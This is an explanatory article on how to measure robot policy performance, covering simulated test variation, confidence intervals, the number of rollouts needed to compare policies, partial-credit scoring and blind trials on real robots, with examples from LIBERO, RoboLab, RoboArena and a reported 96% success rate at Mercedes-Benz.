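Varying the conditions of a simulated task is much like adding inputs to a software test. It takes little effort, and nobody has to work out the expected result each time, because the success predicate applies to any arrangement of the objects. Wang, Zhang and colleagues, in *LIBERO-X*, also combine changes, since a real kitchen may differ from the training scenes in several ways at once. Their test has five levels, ranging from small shifts in position to reworded instructions about unfamiliar objects in rearranged scenes, and each level keeps the changes from the levels below it. The policies they tested did much worse as the changes accumulated.

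However, a single failure proves less about a robot policy than about a program, because the policy may succeed on its next attempt from the same position. Evaluators therefore have to compare success rates.

New test conditions cannot reveal errors in the simulator's physics, because every rollout uses the same physics model. If that model is wrong about when a cup slips from the gripper, testing 10,000 new arrangements repeats the mistake, just as running a wrong gold query on 10,000 new databases does.

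For simple tasks with rigid objects, such errors may not matter much. When Li and colleagues varied the weight of the can and the friction of the gripper and the cabinet, success rates changed by up to 15%, but the simulated scores still tracked the real ones well. Jain and colleagues combined real robot movements with simulated images and concluded that most of the mismatch in their tests came from the images.

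Tasks that depend on delicate contact are harder to simulate. Jain and colleagues report that current simulators handle soft objects and complex contact poorly. *X2Real* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.84 between simulated and real scores, but its policy did badly in simulation on three tasks that require precision. A simulator can therefore reject a policy that would work on a real robot.

Contact can also magnify tiny errors. Jiang and colleagues ran one LIBERO task from the same starting state on two computers with different processors. A tiny difference in the simulated state grew as the gripper grasped and lifted a bowl. It appeared in the camera images at step 54 and in the robot's actions at step 58. At step 88, only one of the two runs counted as a success. An error in the friction model could change individual results in the same way, even if it hardly affected averages over many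 rollouts.

Simulated robots do not wear out, which makes their tests easier to repeat. An evaluator can simulate a worn gripper by lowering its friction, but must know how wear changes a real gripper. Measuring that change and checking whether a policy still works as the parts age both require repeated trials on a real robot.

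## How many robot trials a comparison needs

A deterministic program needs only one run per input, but a robot policy can succeed at a task on one attempt and fail on the next. Its measured success rate is therefore an estimate from a limited number of rollouts, and a second round of testing would probably give a different figure.

This applies even when a simulator repeats a rollout exactly, as it did when Jiang and colleagues reran rollouts on the same computer. A repeatable rollout still covers only one starting arrangement, and the evaluator wants to know how the robot performs across all the arrangements it could face.

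### How precise a success rate is

A confidence interval is a range of true success rates that fit the observed results reasonably well. Jiang and colleagues use a version called the Wilson interval. If a policy succeeds in a share p of n independent rollouts, the interval has

centre = (p + z²/2n) / (1 + z²/n)

half-width = z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²) / (1 + z²/n)

For a 95% interval, z is 1.96. Intervals calculated this way contain the true success rate in about 95% of experiments. With 61 successes in 100 rollouts, the centre is 0.606 and the half-width is 0.094, so the interval runs from 51% to 70%. Halving the interval's width would take roughly four times as many rollouts.

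Comparing two policies takes more rollouts, because both rates are uncertain. Suppose an evaluator accepts a 5% risk of reporting a difference that doesn't exist and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real one. If the true rates are p₁ and p₂ and the two sets of rollouts are independent, each policy needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

For rates of 95% and 97%, this is 7.84 × 0.0766 / 0.0004, or about 1,500 rollouts per policy.

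Ruling out rare failures also takes many rollouts. A policy that fails once in 1,000 attempts has a 0.999^n probability of completing n rollouts without a failure, which drops below 5% at about 3,000 rollouts. An evaluator therefore needs about 3,000 rollouts with no failures to show, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. If one rollout fails, the evaluator needs about 4,700 in total.

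| What the evaluator wants to show | Rollouts needed |
|---|---|
| A policy at 70% is better than one at 50% | About 90 per policy |
| A policy at 97% is better than one at 95% | About 1,500 per policy |
| A policy at 96% is better than one at 95% | About 6,700 per policy |
| The failure rate is below 1 in 100 | About 300, with no failure |
| The failure rate is below 1 in 1,000 | About 3,000, with no failure |

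### Ten tasks for a simulated humanoid

The figure of 61 in 100 comes from a test of whether general-purpose language models can control a robot, described in Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026). A model writes and runs code to steer a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. The ten tasks include playing a melody on a toy piano, making the winning move in a chess puzzle, loading a dishwasher and watering plants.

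For each task, the model gets five practice episodes, each in a different scene, during which it can write notes and code. It then attempts the task in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and layouts. Each attempt is a fresh run that starts with a copy of the model's files. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 scored episodes, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 43 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol in 41. Chance would rarely produce a lead as large as Astra's, but it could easily produce the two-episode difference between Fable and Sol.

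The interval of 51% to 70% assumes that Astra's 100 episodes were independent attempts with the same chance of success. But Astra succeeded in all ten episodes with the piano, the abacus and the conveyor belt, and it never got a piece of laundry into the washing machine. How this affects the interval depends on what the evaluator wants to know.

The interval is somewhat too wide if the question is only about these ten tasks. Results vary little within tasks that Astra always or never completes, so most of the uncertainty comes from the other six. Accounting for this gives a margin of at most about 8 points either way. This calculation is still rough, because ten successes in ten episodes are compatible with a true rate as low as 72%.

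The interval is far too narrow for conclusions about household and industrial tasks in general. For that purpose, the sample is ten tasks, with success rates from 0% to 100%, and another ten might give a very different average. Treating the tasks as a random sample gives a margin of more than 20 points either way. An evaluator would need more tasks to reduce that margin, because adding episodes to the same tasks would barely change it.

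The practice notes also link episodes. All ten scored attempts at a task start from the same notes, so one bad idea in them can spoil all ten. To measure how reliably a model learns a task, an evaluator would have to repeat the practice as well as the scored attempts.

### Claimed records in simulation

Developers often present a small gain on a simulated benchmark as a new record. Jiang and colleagues checked how many of these claims the published scores could support:

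| Benchmark | Claimed records that were provably significant |
|---|---|
| LIBERO | 19.8% |
| SimplerEnv | 19.7% |
| RoboCasa | 53.3% |
| RoboTwin 2.0 | 73.7% |

Most papers publish only an average score, and the same two averages can come from many different patterns of success and failure. Jiang and colleagues counted a gain as provably significant only if every pattern consistent with the published averages would pass a statistical test at the 5% level. The remaining claims on LIBERO, about four in five, are therefore unproven, but many may be true. Fewer teams have reported results on RoboCasa and RoboTwin 2.0, so the scores there are further apart, and larger gaps are easier to prove. The higher shares of provably significant gains on those benchmarks therefore don't show that their users are more careful.

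An example shows why the individual outcomes matter. Suppose two policies attempt the same 2,000 starting arrangements. The old one succeeds in 1,940 and the new one in 1,956, or 97.0% and 97.8%. Let u be the number of arrangements in which only the new policy succeeds, and v the number in which only the old one does. Leaving out a small correction, the gain is significant if

(u − v) / √(u + v) > 1.645

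The difference u − v is always 16, but the sum u + v depends on which rollouts failed. If the new policy fails only where the old one also failed, u is 16 and v is 0, so the result is 4.0 and the gain is clearly significant. If the two policies never fail on the same arrangement, u is 60 and v is 44, so the result is 1.57, just too low to be significant. Readers would need a file with the 2,000 pairs of outcomes to tell these cases apart, because the two averages are the same in both.

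Jiang and colleagues therefore recommend that benchmarks with a fixed test set require developers to publish the outcome of every trial. With such data, a lead of three rollouts in 2,000 can be significant if the new policy never fails where the old one succeeded. Testing both policies on the same arrangements can also reduce the number of rollouts needed. In the most favourable case, an evaluator could distinguish a 95% success rate from a 97% one with about 400 shared arrangements instead of 1,500 separate rollouts per policy.

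Even if papers published their trial outcomes, some reported gains would still be due to chance. If 20 teams test policies that are no better than the old record, on average one will find a "significant" gain at the 5% level, and that team is the most likely to publish. A test on new arrangements would usually not reproduce the gain.

The Chinese news report *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4*, from 新智元, describes Claude Opus 5.5's win over GPT-6 Astra on the simulated benchmark RoboColiseum as an upset. The scores were 76.28% and 75.99%, a gap of 0.29 percentage points. If these were simple success rates from separate rollouts, confirming a real difference of that size would take about 340,000 rollouts per model.

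### Credit for part of a task

Pass-or-fail scoring gives a robot that drops the bowl just outside the drawer the same score as one that never moves. Some benchmarks therefore also give credit for the steps a robot completes. Artificial Analysis does this in its humanoid test, where GPT-6.2 Astra had 61 successes and scored 71.0 with partial credit, while Fable 5.2 had 43 successes and scored 57.5. Partial credit reduced the gap between them from 18 points to 13.5.

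Yang, Dagli and colleagues, in *RoboLab*, present 120 simulated tasks for policies that learned from real demonstrations. They divide each task into subtasks, such as moving an apple to a plate, and each subtask into events, such as grasping the apple, holding it over the plate and letting go. By default, all the events count equally, and a fully successful rollout scores 1. The policy π0.5 did best of the five they tested:

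| Difficulty | Rollouts fully successful | Average partial score |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | 29.7% | 0.39 |
| Moderate | 31.5% | 0.51 |
| Complex | 13.5% | 0.44 |

On complex tasks, π0.5 earned nearly half of the credit but rarely finished. Yang and colleagues conclude that current policies often understand part of a task but fail in the last stages. Partial scores can also distinguish between weak policies. Three of the five never completed a complex task, but their partial scores ranged from 0.09 to 0.12.

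Partial credit also usually gives a narrower interval for the same number of rollouts. Any score between 0 and 1 with mean m has a variance of at most m(1 − m), and it reaches that maximum only if every rollout scores either 0 or 1. However, the interval is for the mean score rather than the success rate, so evaluators have to decide whether the mean score is worth measuring.

In the table, π0.5 has a higher partial score on complex tasks than on simple ones, though it completes the complex tasks less than half as often. A long task has more early steps on which a policy can earn credit, so partial scores are better for comparing policies on one task than for comparing tasks.

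The weights can also decide which policy wins. Suppose a task has four equally weighted events. Policy A always completes only the first two, so it scores 0.50. Policy B completes all four in 45% of its rollouts and none in the rest, so it scores 0.45. Partial credit ranks A first even though only B ever completes the task. RoboLab lets users change the weights for each task, which makes the choice explicit but leaves it to the evaluator. Yang and colleagues add that the method fails for open-ended instructions such as "clean up all the laundry", which need a human judge.

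Checking the individual steps can also reveal faults in a rollout that passes. In one of RoboLab's successful rollouts, the robot dropped a milk jug short of the bin before getting it in, and put in an orange that did not belong there. RoboLab records wrong grasps, drops and collisions separately from success, so a user who cares about these errors doesn't have to rely on a single combined number.

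Even an ordinary success predicate involves judgements of this kind. To pass the coffee task in the humanoid test, the robot must pour at least 150 millilitres through the filter and spill no more than 5%. In the plant task, it can spill up to 20% of the water. As with the mugs and plates on LIBERO, a different limit could change the score.

### Trials on real robots

In trials on a real robot, a person usually has to put the objects back after every rollout and can never place them exactly the same way. Motors warm up, gripper pads wear down and the daylight changes. If an evaluator runs all of one policy's trials in the morning and all of another's in the afternoon, these changes can look like a difference between the policies. Interleaving the trials in random order spreads these effects over both policies.

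People also often judge whether a rollout succeeded, and they may disagree about, for example, whether a shirt is folded neatly enough. An evaluator who hopes the new policy will win may count its borderline attempts as successes or give it an easier starting position. In a blind trial, the evaluator does not know which policy is running. In a blind paired comparison, the two policies also attempt the task one right after the other, from nearly the same starting arrangement.

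RoboArena (2025) applies this method across seven universities and research institutes. Evaluators choose their own tasks and scenes, run two policies without knowing which is which, and record the one they prefer. The first study covered seven policies and more than 600 paired evaluations. The comparisons produce Elo ratings, as used in chess, so a policy gains more for beating a strong opponent than a weak one. These ratings rank the policies but don't measure how often each succeeds, so the top-ranked policy could still fail often.

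Yang and colleagues used RoboArena to check their simulated benchmark. Four policies had scores on both, and the two rankings were identical. This is encouraging but limited evidence, because an unrelated benchmark would produce the same ranking of four policies by chance one time in 24.

A laboratory can control conditions more tightly than a network of volunteers. The Toyota Research Institute's *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025) compared policies trained on many tasks with policies trained on a single task. It used blind trials in random order, with 1,800 rollouts on real robots and more than 47,000 in simulation. The policies trained on many tasks were more successful and needed less data to learn a new task.

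Running robots in parallel makes larger samples practical. The robotics company XDOF tests language models on 16 tasks with a two-armed robot and repeats each task 30 times, according to the Chinese news report *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (量子位, 2026). Six identical stations can complete all 480 trials in a day, and people label the steps, failed grasps and collisions. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 41.2% of trials, compared with 19.6% for GPT-6 Astra two months earlier. If both models completed all 480 trials, the 21.6-point gain has a margin of error of about 6 points either way.

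The results for single tasks are much less precise. If a model succeeds in 15 of 30 trials, the interval runs from 33% to 67%. At XDOF's pace, distinguishing a 95% success rate from a 97% one on a single task would take all six stations more than six days.

Small samples are enough when differences are large. In a test described in 机器之心's *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026), GPT-6 Astra used a robot arm to put a red block in a bowl, succeeding in 19 of 20 attempts, but fitted a round puzzle piece into its slot in only 2 of 20. The confidence intervals are 76% to 99% for the block and 3% to 30% for the puzzle piece, so the second task was clearly harder. But the 95% success rate with the block would be weak evidence that Astra was better at that task than a model that succeeded 85% of the time.

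### The 96% at Mercedes-Benz

In November 2026, *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) announced a new Google DeepMind model for controlling robots. In a trial on Mercedes-Benz production lines, a humanoid robot running DeepMind's models had a reported success rate of 96%. According to 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), the robot, Apptronik's Apollo 2, picked metal brackets out of bins of loose parts at plants in Hungary and Germany and put them into containers in the order the line needed. One model kept track of the work and another controlled the arms and hands.

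According to 凤凰网科技, Google DeepMind has not disclosed the number of trials, how long they took or the pace of the line. The uncertainty in the 96% success rate depends heavily on the number of trials. The 95% confidence interval would be 80% to 99% for 24 successes in 25 attempts, and 95% to 97% for 960 in 1,000.

The meaning of a success rate also depends on what counts as one attempt. If the robot places each bracket correctly 96% of the time and its errors are independent, it fills a container of 20 brackets without a mistake only 44% of the time. If 96% is the rate for whole containers, the robot is far more reliable. Readers also need to know whether the robot could try again after dropping a part and whether people helped it.

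The figure is for one task in a proof of concept, and the model did less well on some others. According to 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026), Google DeepMind tested the model on more than 200 tasks. It closed a toolbox lid in 93% of attempts, took down a hanging mug and put it on a table in 75%, and swept rubbish into a dustpan in 52%. The previous model did much worse on all three tasks and never managed to close the lid or sweep up the rubbish.

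A factory may need an error rate far below 4%. A manufacturer that can tolerate one misplaced bracket in 1,000 would want about 3,000 correct placements in a row. A robot that fails 4% of the time has less than a 2% chance of completing even the first 100 placements without an error.
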